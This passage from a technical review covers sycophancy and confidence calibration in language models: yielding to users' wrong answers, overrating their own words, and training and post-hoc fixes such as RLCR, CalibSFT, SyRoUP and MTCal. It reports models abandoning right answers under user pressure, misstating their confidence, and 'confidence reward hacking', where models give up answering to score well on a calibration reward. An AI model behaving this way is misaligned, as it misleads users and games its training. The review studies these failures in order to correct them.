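The base models lie within about 6 points of each other, while the tuned ones in chat format range from 11 to 42, so most of the difference between these models arises after pretraining. Within each family, the larger model ends up better calibrated. The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training causes the difference. One possible cause is rewarding agreement. Another is that reward models tend to score confident replies higher whether or not they are right, as earlier work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

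### Models that were unsure to begin with

A model may also follow the user because it is uncertain of the answer. Yao and colleagues describe this with two quantities: the gap, which is the model's log-probability for its own answer minus its log-probability for the user's, and the push, which is the amount by which a suggestion shrinks the gap. The model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If a model gives its own answer 90% and the user's 5%, the gap is about 2.9, and a push of 2 does not change the answer. At 50% and 40%, the gap is only 0.2, and the same push flips the answer. Two models can therefore have the same push and still differ in how often they switch to the user's answer.

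Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured uncertainty separately from yielding with a method they call MUSE. They asked each question up to 100 times and calculated the entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_{a} \hat p(a)\log_2 \hat p(a),$$

where $\hat p(a)$ is the share of samples with answer $a$. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, 1 bit if it splits evenly between two and 2 bits if it splits evenly between four. They then let the model choose among four options, proposed a wrong fifth one and recorded how often it switched. Seven models answered questions on medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business.

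The table shows the percentage of answers switched in two of the four subjects, with "certain" meaning an entropy of exactly zero.

| Model | Diagnosis, certain | Diagnosis, uncertain | Economics, certain | Economics, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 48.9 | 67.2 | 20.0 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.9 | 53.2 | 11.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 48.2 | 7.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
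| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.4 | 14.8 | 5.6 | 12.4 |
| Average of all seven | 29.0 | 39.6 | 10.1 | 37.6 |

Almost every model is more likely to switch answers when it is uncertain, sometimes much more likely, but uncertainty explains much less of the difference between models. Olmo gave varying answers to as many as 75% of the questions in a subject and still switched least. Qwen switched more often on diagnoses it was certain of than Olmo did on those it was unsure about.

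Uncertainty also accounts for only a small part of the switching. Leaving out every uncertain question lowers the average switching rate from 31.3% to 29.0% in diagnosis and from 12.6% to 10.1% in economics. Guo, Yan and colleagues call the remainder pure sycophancy and attribute it to alignment training, but they tested no base models, so their data can't show its cause. Zero entropy is also a generous definition of certainty, because a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times. They also counted switches away from wrong answers as well as right ones.

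Yang and colleagues, whose logic puzzles came up earlier, give uncertainty a much larger role. The puzzles were part of an October 2026 experiment with 103,939 replies, in which eight models faced 200 questions under 13 kinds of pressure. Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted whether a reply would end up endorsing the user's answer, then removed one factor at a time to see how much worse the fit became. They measured fit with McFadden's R², which is 0 for a model that predicts the average rate everywhere and was 0.523 for theirs. Removing the type of task lowered it by 0.485, the model family by 0.139 and the pressure tactic by 0.009. (The losses add up to more than 0.523 because the factors interact.)

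The models endorsed a wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts and in 29.7% of those about hard puzzles. Yang and colleagues varied the puzzles' difficulty by the number of clues needed to refute the user's answer. The rate was 6.4% when one clue was enough and 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. Reasoning lowered the rate. With its reasoning mode at maximum, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1% of the hard puzzles instead of 24.4%, and its rate of giving in on them fell from 12.5% to zero. Claude Sonnet 5's rate also fell to zero, from 19.2%.

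The ranking of the factors depends on which tasks, tactics and models the experiment included. The tasks ranged from simple facts to personal choices with no correct answer, where models endorsed the user's view 77% of the time, so task type was bound to matter a great deal. The tactics were all variations on repeating the same claim. Plain repetition worked in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more often than adding a fallacy (12.9%) or an emotional appeal (13.2%). Model family would matter more in an experiment with one kind of question and a wider range of models.

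High confidence does not keep every model from abandoning its answer. When an objection named another answer, most of the post-trained models that Yao and colleagues tested gave up answers they were confident in nearly as often as answers they were unsure of. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and chose a letter without explanation, whereas Yang and colleagues used much stronger models that could check the claim in their reply.

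When a model accepts the user's answer to a puzzle it can't solve, the danger is that the suggestion makes it more confident in a wrong answer.

### Overrating its own words

Such an increase in confidence could come from a bias towards the model's own statements. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested for this bias with the comparison described earlier, which presents the same answer as either the model's own or the user's. They included all four options of each question, so the proportion of right answers was the same in both cases.

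The six open models gave the same answer more confidence when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The models were overconfident about the user's answers too. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%, but their average total was 135% to 243%, depending on the measure, when the options appeared as the user's answers, and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

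This is evidence against simple deference. A model that deferred to the user would be more confident in an answer when the user supplied it, but these models were less confident. However, the user in this experiment only presented an answer, without claiming to believe it or objecting to anything, so the result doesn't rule out deference to a user who insists.

The same bias could also explain how a model becomes confident in a wrong answer it has just adopted from a user. If the user suggests B and the model replies with B, then B is in the model's own turn when the user asks how sure it is, and the bias would raise its confidence. This is an inference, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues filled in the answers themselves and did not test answers that a model had adopted from a user.

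Other experiments support the inference only in part. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and a model persuaded by its opponent usually became much more confident. Some of that increase may be reasonable, since the model had heard its opponent's arguments. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) describes models that could not fully check the claims they were given. Seeing a wrong answer first raised their average confidence from 45.5% to 69.2%, while accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.0%. In a related comparison, confidence rose by 29 points when the answer changed and by 11 when it didn't. These confidence results are exploratory, but they fit the inference well.

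*Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tests models on spatial and physical reasoning, suggests a milder failure. Models gave up right answers after three identical assertions but reported almost the same confidence as before. No model's average moved by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is enough to mislead a user, even though the models need not become more confident when they adopt the wrong answer. In Tran's conversations, described above, adopting a wrong suggestion also raised P(True) very little.

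### Confidence that forms separately from accuracy

Stated confidence might stay high because the way the network produces it depends little on whether the answer is right. Two interpretability studies looked for this inside small open models.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They took wrong answers that the model had rated highly, replaced each one in the transcript with the correct answer, and measured how much the model's preference for high ratings over low ones changed. By tracing which components caused the change, they found a circuit, meaning a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, that used fewer than 0.6% of the possible connections. Removing it eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. In Qwen, they also searched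 for the circuit that retrieves the answer. Only about three of the ten most important components in one circuit were also among the top ten in the other.

In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's wrong answers with a paraphrase of the right answer, another plausible wrong answer or something unrelated. The preference for high ratings fell by about the same amount each time (8.5 for the right answer, 7.7 for the plausible wrong one and 8.7 for the unrelated one). They conclude that the model's confidence depends on whether it gave the answer, not on whether the answer is true.

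The control complicates the idea that models overrate their own words, because substitute answers placed in the model's turn lost the high rating. The model apparently treats an answer it produced differently from one that somebody else inserted. The control doesn't cover answers adopted from the user, which fall in between because the model writes them, but only after reading them. Zhao and colleagues also selected cases in which inserting the right answer sharply lowered confidence. In other cases it raised confidence, and there they found a different circuit, so stated confidence does sometimes reflect whether an answer is correct.

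*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared two directions in a model's activation space. One predicted how often the model would get a question right, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5 7B, the projection onto the accuracy direction had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though nobody had asked the model about its confidence. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical).

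The similarity depended on how the model was asked. When the model only rated its chance of solving a problem, a related pair of directions reached a similarity of +0.26. When it had to rate and solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activity associated with high confidence tended to accompany low accuracy. Miao and Ungar suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence, but they did not test this.

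Both studies also adjusted the activations and greatly reduced the ECE, which supports the view that models state confidence badly even when they have useful information about their accuracy. Neither study included a user's suggestion, and the models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Miao and Ungar also asked about the chance of solving a problem rather than confidence in a particular answer. Still, if the information about accuracy and the stated confidence are separate signals, a suggestion could change one without the other, which would help explain why the measures in Tran's experiment moved in different directions.

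### What this means for the training target

If the main problem is a reward for agreement, the obvious remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest sufficient correction, a penalty on replies that agree with a false claim:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

With this penalty, the model still agrees as often as it did before preference training. If SFT has already made it sycophantic, the gain would be modest, and the SFT examples would need attention too. The penalty also requires developers to know which claims are false and to detect agreement reliably, and it doesn't address stated confidence.

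If a model gives in because it is unsure, training it to keep its first answer on questions it can't solve would teach it to defend guesses. For those questions, it is better to train the model's stated confidence. The training set should include questions the model usually gets wrong, and the scoring should reward low confidence on them. How much the confidence should change after a suggestion also depends on how reliable the user is.

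If a model is biased towards its own words, its training data would need to include conversations in which it has already adopted a wrong answer and the user then asks how sure it is. Training only on examples in which the model resists would leave out this situation, so the model could remain overconfident whenever it gave in.

If stated confidence forms separately from accuracy, making a model stick to its answers won't fix its stated confidence, and developers have to train that confidence directly. They could use a probe's estimate as the target, since it gives a graded value for each question. But Tran's probe became less reliable under pressure, and a model trained to match such a probe after a suggestion would learn the probe's mistakes. Developers could instead use whether the final answer was right. This target is cruder, with only a yes or no per answer, but a user's suggestion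 can't change whether a given answer is right.

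## How is a model trained to state calibrated confidence when nobody is pressing it?

Developers mostly calibrate models on ordinary questions, using the correctness of the model's own answers as the training signal. In supervised training, they collect the model's answers, grade them and train the model to predict the grades. In reinforcement learning, the model states a confidence with each answer, and its reward depends on both that confidence and whether the answer is correct.

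### Learning from graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, had open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters answer questions from public datasets. They graded multiple-choice answers by matching the letter and open-ended ones with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Then they trained each model to predict, from a question and an answer, whether the answer was right. (The grades themselves contain errors. In a check on five subjects, GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate of a model's accuracy differed from the human estimate by 8.7 percentage points on average.)

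They compared three versions of the predictor. One was a probe on the last layer of an unchanged model. Another used the same probe but also adjusted the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and the third combined LoRA with a prompt asking whether the answer was correct, which makes it a trained form of P(True). LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, up to a fixed scaling factor:

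$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Kapoor and colleagues used a rank of 8, so $B$ would be 4,096 by 8 and $A$ would be 8 by 4,096. Training would change only the 65,536 numbers in $B$ and $A$, which is 0.4% as many as $W$ contains.

The probe alone was enough to beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended ones required LoRA. About 1,000 graded answers were nearly as useful as 20,000, and examples beyond about 5,000 added little. Training also needed a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. Average ECE over six models was 10.8 points with the penalty and 29.9 without it, although AUROC was about 0.7 either way.

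Kapoor and colleagues also tested what the predictor had learned by replacing the answers in the training data with wrong ones while keeping the original grades. The model could then predict the grades only from the questions, for example by learning which topics it usually gets wrong. It still did about as well as the probe, though clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. Part of the learned confidence is therefore an estimate of how hard the question is, and that estimate would stay the same if a user talked the model into a different answer.

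This kind of training produces a separate predictor of whether an answer is correct, and the confidence a model states in its reply can remain as poorly calibrated as before. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 after fine-tuning, but 0.04 is for stated confidence and 0.73 is for a trained probe, so the increase doesn't show that stated confidence improved.

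Other methods train the stated number itself. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including one that fine-tunes a model directly on a version of the Brier score. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the right target depends on when the model states its confidence. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence before answering should be 0.6. After it answers, the target should be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

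### A reward for honest confidence

Reasoning models learn to work through a problem in writing before they answer, usually by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for miscalibration. Their method, developed at MIT, is called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With $y$ for correctness (1 or 0) and $p$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

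$$R = y - (p-y)^2.$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-p)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-p^2$. Let $a$ be the true probability that the answer is right. The expected value of $y$ is then $a$, and the expected value of the penalty is the Brier score worked out in the first section, $(p-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. So

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = a - (p-a)^2 - a(1-a) = a^2 - (p-a)^2.$$

For a given answer, the model can change only its stated confidence $p$, and the expected reward is highest when $p$ equals $a$, the probability that the answer is right. If that probability is 70%, stating a confidence of 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for a confidence of 1.0 and 0.45 for 0.5.

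An honest model earns $a^2$, which increases with $a$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is never more than $a^2$.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed. The model wrote 32 replies per question, each with reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a stated confidence. Training made the replies with above-average rewards more likely.

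The table compares RLCR with the untrained model and with a model trained for correctness alone. It also includes a separate 7B model trained to grade the correctness-trained model's answers. ECE is in percentage points, and the last three columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
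| None | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, plus separate grader | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made stated confidence far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, though, that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. The answer likelihood of the correctness-trained model separated them slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was 36 points. That model had usually reached its answer during its reasoning, before writing it out, so it gave nearly every answer a high probability.

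Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an average ECE of 21 points on the other datasets is still high. Results on single datasets can also mislead. The correctness-trained model reports 85% to 100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated by luck on one commonsense dataset where all the models got about 90% of the questions right.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to write such an analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. RLCR without the analysis had an ECE of 9 points.

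### When a wrong answer earns more

The reward for correct answers has to be large enough. Without it, a model that accurately states its chance $a$ of being right receives an average reward of $-a(1-a)$. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then receives −0.21 on average, while an empty reply with a confidence of 0 receives 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model without the reward for correct answers, its accuracy fell to zero, while its ECE and Brier score were perfect.

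Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can also happen when the reward includes a bonus for correctness. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards on a HotpotQA variant with missing evidence. The table gives accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $0$ | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
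| $1-(1-p)^2$ (as in RLCR) | $-p^2$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| $1-2(1-p)^2$ | $-2p^2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| $1+\ln p$ | $\ln(1-p)$ | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| $-(1-p)^2$ | $-p^2$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the third row, the calibration penalty is twice as large as in RLCR. A model that reports its true chance $a$ of being right then has an expected reward of $a - 2a(1-a) = a(2a-1)$, which is negative whenever $a$ is below one half. On those questions, the model does better by giving up on the answer and reporting a confidence of 0, for a reward of 0. This is why it lost more than half of its right answers on the hard questions and only about a sixth on the easy ones. With the logarithmic reward in the fourth row, giving up is better whenever $a$ is below about 0.65.

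A flawed reward doesn't always lead a model to give up. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. Damani and colleagues also tried the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA with their larger model, which kept an accuracy of 59.5%. The formula shows what a model could gain by giving up, but the model may never learn to do so in a particular training run.

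Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe in general. Let $f(p)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(p)$ the reward for a wrong one. Three conditions must hold at every confidence between 0 and 1, with the last one applying as $p$ approaches 0:

$$\frac{f'(p)}{p-1} = \frac{g'(p)}{p} = h(p), \qquad h(p) \le 0, \qquad f(0) \ge g(0).$$

The first two make honesty the best policy. As $p$ increases, the expected reward changes at the rate

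$$a f'(p) + (1-a)g'(p) = h(p)\,(p-a).$$

If $h$ is negative, the expected reward rises until $p$ reaches $a$ and falls after that. (If $h$ is zero, as with a plain reward for correctness, honesty costs nothing but gains nothing either.)

The third condition, that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at a confidence of 0, removes the reason to give up. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, the same is then true at every other confidence, so an honest model's expected reward never falls as its chance of being right increases. RLCR's reward only just meets this condition, because $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are both 0. The reward with the doubled penalty doesn't meet it, because $f(0)$ is −1 and $g(0)$ is 0.

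A reward that doesn't always favor the answer most likely to be correct could be particularly harmful when users suggest answers. If a model gave a user's suggestion almost no chance of being correct, it could get a higher reward for adopting that suggestion with near-zero confidence than for giving its own uncertain answer. Its stated confidence would be well calibrated even though it had replaced its own answer with one it rated as almost certainly wrong.

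### Too few confidence values to learn from

Even a sound reward can only teach a model about the confidence values it states during training. RLCR worked less well on Qwen3 8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 36 points after correctness training and still 23 after RLCR. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3 8B and two other recent open models reported confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies, and they reported high confidence even when their answers were wrong.

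The formula for the training update shows why this is hard to undo. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states the $i$-th confidence value, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it and $J$ the average reward over all values. Training changes the model's raw score for that value, $\eta_i$, in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

If the model says "30%" in one reply out of a hundred, the update is at most a hundredth of the difference between the best and worst rewards, even when 30% is exactly right. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model had changed the confidence values it stated most often without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

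Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning that gets the model to use the whole range of confidence values. The untrained model answers each question 50 times. If $q$ is the share of right answers and $y$ is the correctness of one particular answer, the confidence target for that answer is

$$0.5\,q + 0.5\,y.$$

On a question with 30 right answers out of 50, $q$ is 0.6, so the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6. These targets are a compromise between the two that *CALIBER* distinguishes, since they reflect both the difficulty of the question and the correctness of the answer.

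Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 answers get the same grade, and 61% of the confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1. To balance them, Wang and colleagues drew the same number of examples for each target value. The training data then no longer reflected how often the model is right, but calibration stayed about as good in their tests. They trained the stated confidence on all the answers but the reasoning only on the right ones, so that the model wouldn't learn to copy mistakes.

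The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B, averaged over eight maths benchmarks and eight benchmarks of other kinds, with ECE in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 34.4 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 46.9 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 14.2 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 25.5 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 14.5 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 31.2 | 0.69 |
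| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 8.6 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 18.2 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT also improved average calibration and discrimination when followed by any of four other reinforcement learning methods, although with one of them ECE on maths fell only from 20.0 to 18.5 points. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT made discrimination worse outside maths.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that outputs 90% when asked for its confidence that a certain person was born in 1980, and 90% again when asked about 1990. The person can't have been born in both years, so the number evidently depends on something other than the answer.

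Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, call this answer-independence and identify it as a main cause of overconfidence. When they replaced the answer but kept the question, the distribution of stated confidence barely changed. Their fine-tuning method, also called ADVICE, trains a model to make its confidence depend on the answer. According to a summary on the website Papernotes, it shows the model a right and a wrong answer to the same question and trains it to give the right one clearly higher confidence. According to the same summary, this lowered the ECE of Gemma 2 9B on trivia questions from 21.9 to 6.2 points without hurting accuracy.

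Answer-independence needs its own remedy because calibration training may not fix it. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, studied models that answer questions about images. They swapped the answer in the model's reply for a different one and compared the distributions of confidence before and after. The swap made almost no difference in 58% to 72% of cases for the untrained Qwen3-VL 4B, and in 78% to 89% for a version trained for calibration by reinforcement learning. The comparison is not exact because the trained version gives separate ratings for what it saw and how it reasoned. When they hid the model's entire reply from it, its confidence stayed about the same or rose.

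A model can have a low ECE without evaluating its individual answers. If it gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, it can report 0.9 for every easy question and 0.4 for every hard one and be perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC will also be above 0.5, because it gets easy questions right more often.

But answer-independence is a matter of degree. Damani and colleagues had their RLCR model rate one solution 16 times, then solve the same question 16 times and rate each solution. The ratings varied more between solutions than between repeated ratings of one solution, so they did depend on what the model had written. The answer-swapping experiment by Zhao and colleagues described earlier also fits a weaker claim than full independence. The model's confidence changed when the answer was swapped, but it hardly depended on whether the new answer was true.

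This weakness matters most when a user suggests a wrong answer. Suppose a model usually gets a question right and has learned to report 0.9 confidence on it. If the model rates only the question, it will still report 0.9 after a user persuades it to switch to a wrong answer, because the question hasn't changed. Good calibration on questions without such suggestions doesn't prevent this, because the model's answers there are right as often as usual.

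The experiments on the main training methods did not test whether confidence stays calibrated when a user suggests a wrong answer. Kapoor, Damani, Tan, Wang and their colleagues trained and evaluated their models on benchmark questions in which no user proposes an answer, and the trivia result for ADVICE also comes from such questions. ADVICE's training data comes closest, because the model has to rate wrong answers it is given. A model that learns to give those answers low confidence might do the same for a wrong answer it has taken from a user, but in a real conversation the user's endorsement would still be in the context.

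## Can the confidence be corrected without retraining the model?

Post-hoc calibration corrects a model's confidence without retraining it, using a formula or a small extra network to turn the model's raw score into a better estimate. It takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it works better or does something post-hoc calibration can't.

### Platt scaling

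Platt scaling, the fitted curve described earlier, dates from 1999 and was first meant for an older kind of classifier. Solving its formula for the probability $p$ gives an S-shaped function of the raw score $z$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha z+\beta)}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is, and $\beta$ shifts it sideways. Fitting picks the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Sicilia and colleagues suggest that fewer than 100 marked answers can be enough, since there are only two numbers to fit. To avoid an extreme curve, the fit can use targets slightly below 1 for right answers and slightly above 0 for wrong ones. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives these targets as $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$ and $1/(N_-+2)$, where $N_+$ is the number of right answers and $N_-$ the number of wrong ones. For 60 right and 40 wrong answers, the targets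 are about 0.98 and 0.02.

As long as $\alpha$ is positive, a higher raw score gives a higher probability. The curve therefore can't improve discrimination, and it can't change the answer. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) shows the same for temperature scaling, a simpler correction, on questions about cause and effect. Rescaling changed the calibration error but barely affected the AUROC, and every wrong answer stayed wrong.

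*Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that the curve's fixed shape can also make calibration worse. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Platt scaling doubled the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's answer likelihood on trivia before any pushback. After the first challenge, it made no difference on trivia but helped on science questions.

A more basic problem is that a single curve gives the same raw score the same probability whether or not the user has suggested a wrong answer. Suppose answers with a likelihood of 0.9 are right 85% of the time without a suggestion and 35% of the time after a wrong one. A curve fitted to equal numbers of both would give about 60%, which is wrong in both cases.

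### SyRoUP: a separate curve for each kind of suggestion

SyRoUP, the method of Sicilia and colleagues, adds terms for what the user did. It distinguishes four situations: no suggestion, a suggestion with no mention of confidence, one from a user who claims to be about 20% sure, and one from a user who claims to be about 80% sure. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has a 1 for the situation that applies and a 0 for the others:

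$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha z + \gamma_1^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{u} + z\,\gamma_2^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{u} + \beta$$

The vectors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ hold one number per situation. Since only one entry of $\mathbf{u}$ is 1, the formula for situation $k$ reduces to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (\alpha+\gamma_{2,k})\,z + (\beta+\gamma_{1,k}),$$

which is ordinary Platt scaling with its own slope and shift. SyRoUP is in effect four Platt curves.

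This example prediction uses invented coefficients. Let $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1.5$, with no adjustment when the user suggests nothing. Let the shift be −1.8 for a user who is 20% sure and +0.3 for one who is 80% sure, with a change in slope of −1 for both. The model assigns its answer a likelihood of 0.8, so $z = \ln 0.8 \approx -0.223$.

| Situation | Log-odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 2 × (−0.223) + 1.5 = 1.05 | 0.74 |
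| User 20% sure | 1 × (−0.223) − 0.3 = −0.52 | 0.37 |
| User 80% sure | 1 × (−0.223) + 1.8 = 1.58 | 0.83 |

Coefficients like these would suit users whose confidence is accurate. Someone who is 20% sure is usually wrong, and since models often follow even hesitant users, the model's answer is probably wrong too. But the formula doesn't account for whether the model followed the suggestion. When a user is hesitant, it would lower the model's confidence by the same amount whether the model kept its own right answer or gave in, as long as the two answers had the same likelihood.

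Sicilia and colleagues tested SyRoUP on conversation forecasting with two groups of simulated users. The accurate users were right 20% of the time when they claimed to be 20% sure and 80% of the time when they claimed to be 80% sure. The inaccurate users were right half the time, however sure they claimed to be. The table gives the Brier skill score in percent, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average accuracy.

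| Raw score | Platt, accurate users | SyRoUP, accurate users | Platt, inaccurate users | SyRoUP, inaccurate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | −0.55 | 5.01 | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Answer likelihood, when the prompt also asks for confidence | −0.18 | 1.35 | −0.35 | −0.70 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 2.23 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

SyRoUP helps in every case when users are accurate, though even its best score is low. With inaccurate users, it makes two of the three scores worse, but by amounts small enough to be noise. This is expected, since these users' claimed confidence carries no information about whether their suggestions are right.

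In this test's question-answering tasks, users didn't mention their confidence, and the gain depended on how often they were right. Average accuracy without suggestions was 57%.

| Share of suggestions that were right | Accuracy with a suggestion | Skill score, Platt | Skill score, SyRoUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| 25% | 54% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 74% | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 84% | 2.0% | 13.1% |

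SyRoUP gains most where suggestions move accuracy furthest from 57%, so it is probably learning mostly how accurate the model is with and without a suggestion from these particular users. When every suggestion is wrong, it gains less than one point. The curves were also refitted for each row, whereas a deployed system would keep its old coefficients when its users changed.

### MTCal: a probe trained turn by turn

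Zhang and colleagues train a two-layer probe, MTCal, on a frozen model's activations. Its input consists of thousands of numbers instead of one score and includes information about the conversation so far.

Its training target is unusual. Zhang and colleagues wanted to minimise the ECE at every turn, but sorting answers into bins gives training no gradient to follow. Instead, they sort the answers from each turn into bins by answer likelihood and use each bin's accuracy as the target. If 40 second-turn answers have a likelihood between 0.8 and 0.9 and 18 of them are right, the target for all 40 is 0.45. For a conversation of $T$ turns, the loss is

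$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(c_t-\mathrm{acc}_{t,k}\bigr)^2$$

where $c_t$ is the probe's confidence at turn $t$ and $\mathrm{acc}_{t,k}$ the accuracy of the bin $k$ that the answer belongs to. Training minimises the average of this loss over all conversations. For each dataset, they used 800 questions for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

The table shows the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B after the user's first challenge, in percentage points.

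| Confidence measure | Trivia | Science | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 41.7 | 32.1 | 51.1 |
| Answer likelihood | 26.4 | 21.6 | 35.0 |
| Likelihood with Platt scaling | 26.4 | 13.4 | 33.8 |
| Probe with targets pooled over all turns | 21.3 | 16.3 | 11.9 |
| MTCal | 2.3 | 6.4 | 6.1 |

Across all three models and three datasets, MTCal's ECE after the first challenge was between 2.3 and 9.2 points, which would be hard to match with fine-tuning. The comparison with the pooled probe shows that separate targets for each turn matter a great deal, because a pooled target can be right on average while being too low before the challenge and too high after it.

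MTCal can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones well. Right and wrong answers in the same bin get the same target, so the target provides no signal for telling them apart. On trivia, Llama's Brier score over all turns improved only from 0.222 to 0.200. Because $a(1-a)$ is at most 0.25, a Brier score of 0.200 means a skill score of at most 20%. On the search questions, the limit is 9%.

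The conversations also ended as soon as the model changed its answer, or after five turns. The results for the first challenge therefore include every conversation, but those for later turns include only the ones in which the model had not yet changed its answer. There are also no measurements after the first reply with the new answer. If a model grows surer of a wrong answer over the next few turns, as its bias towards its own words might suggest, this experiment would not show it.

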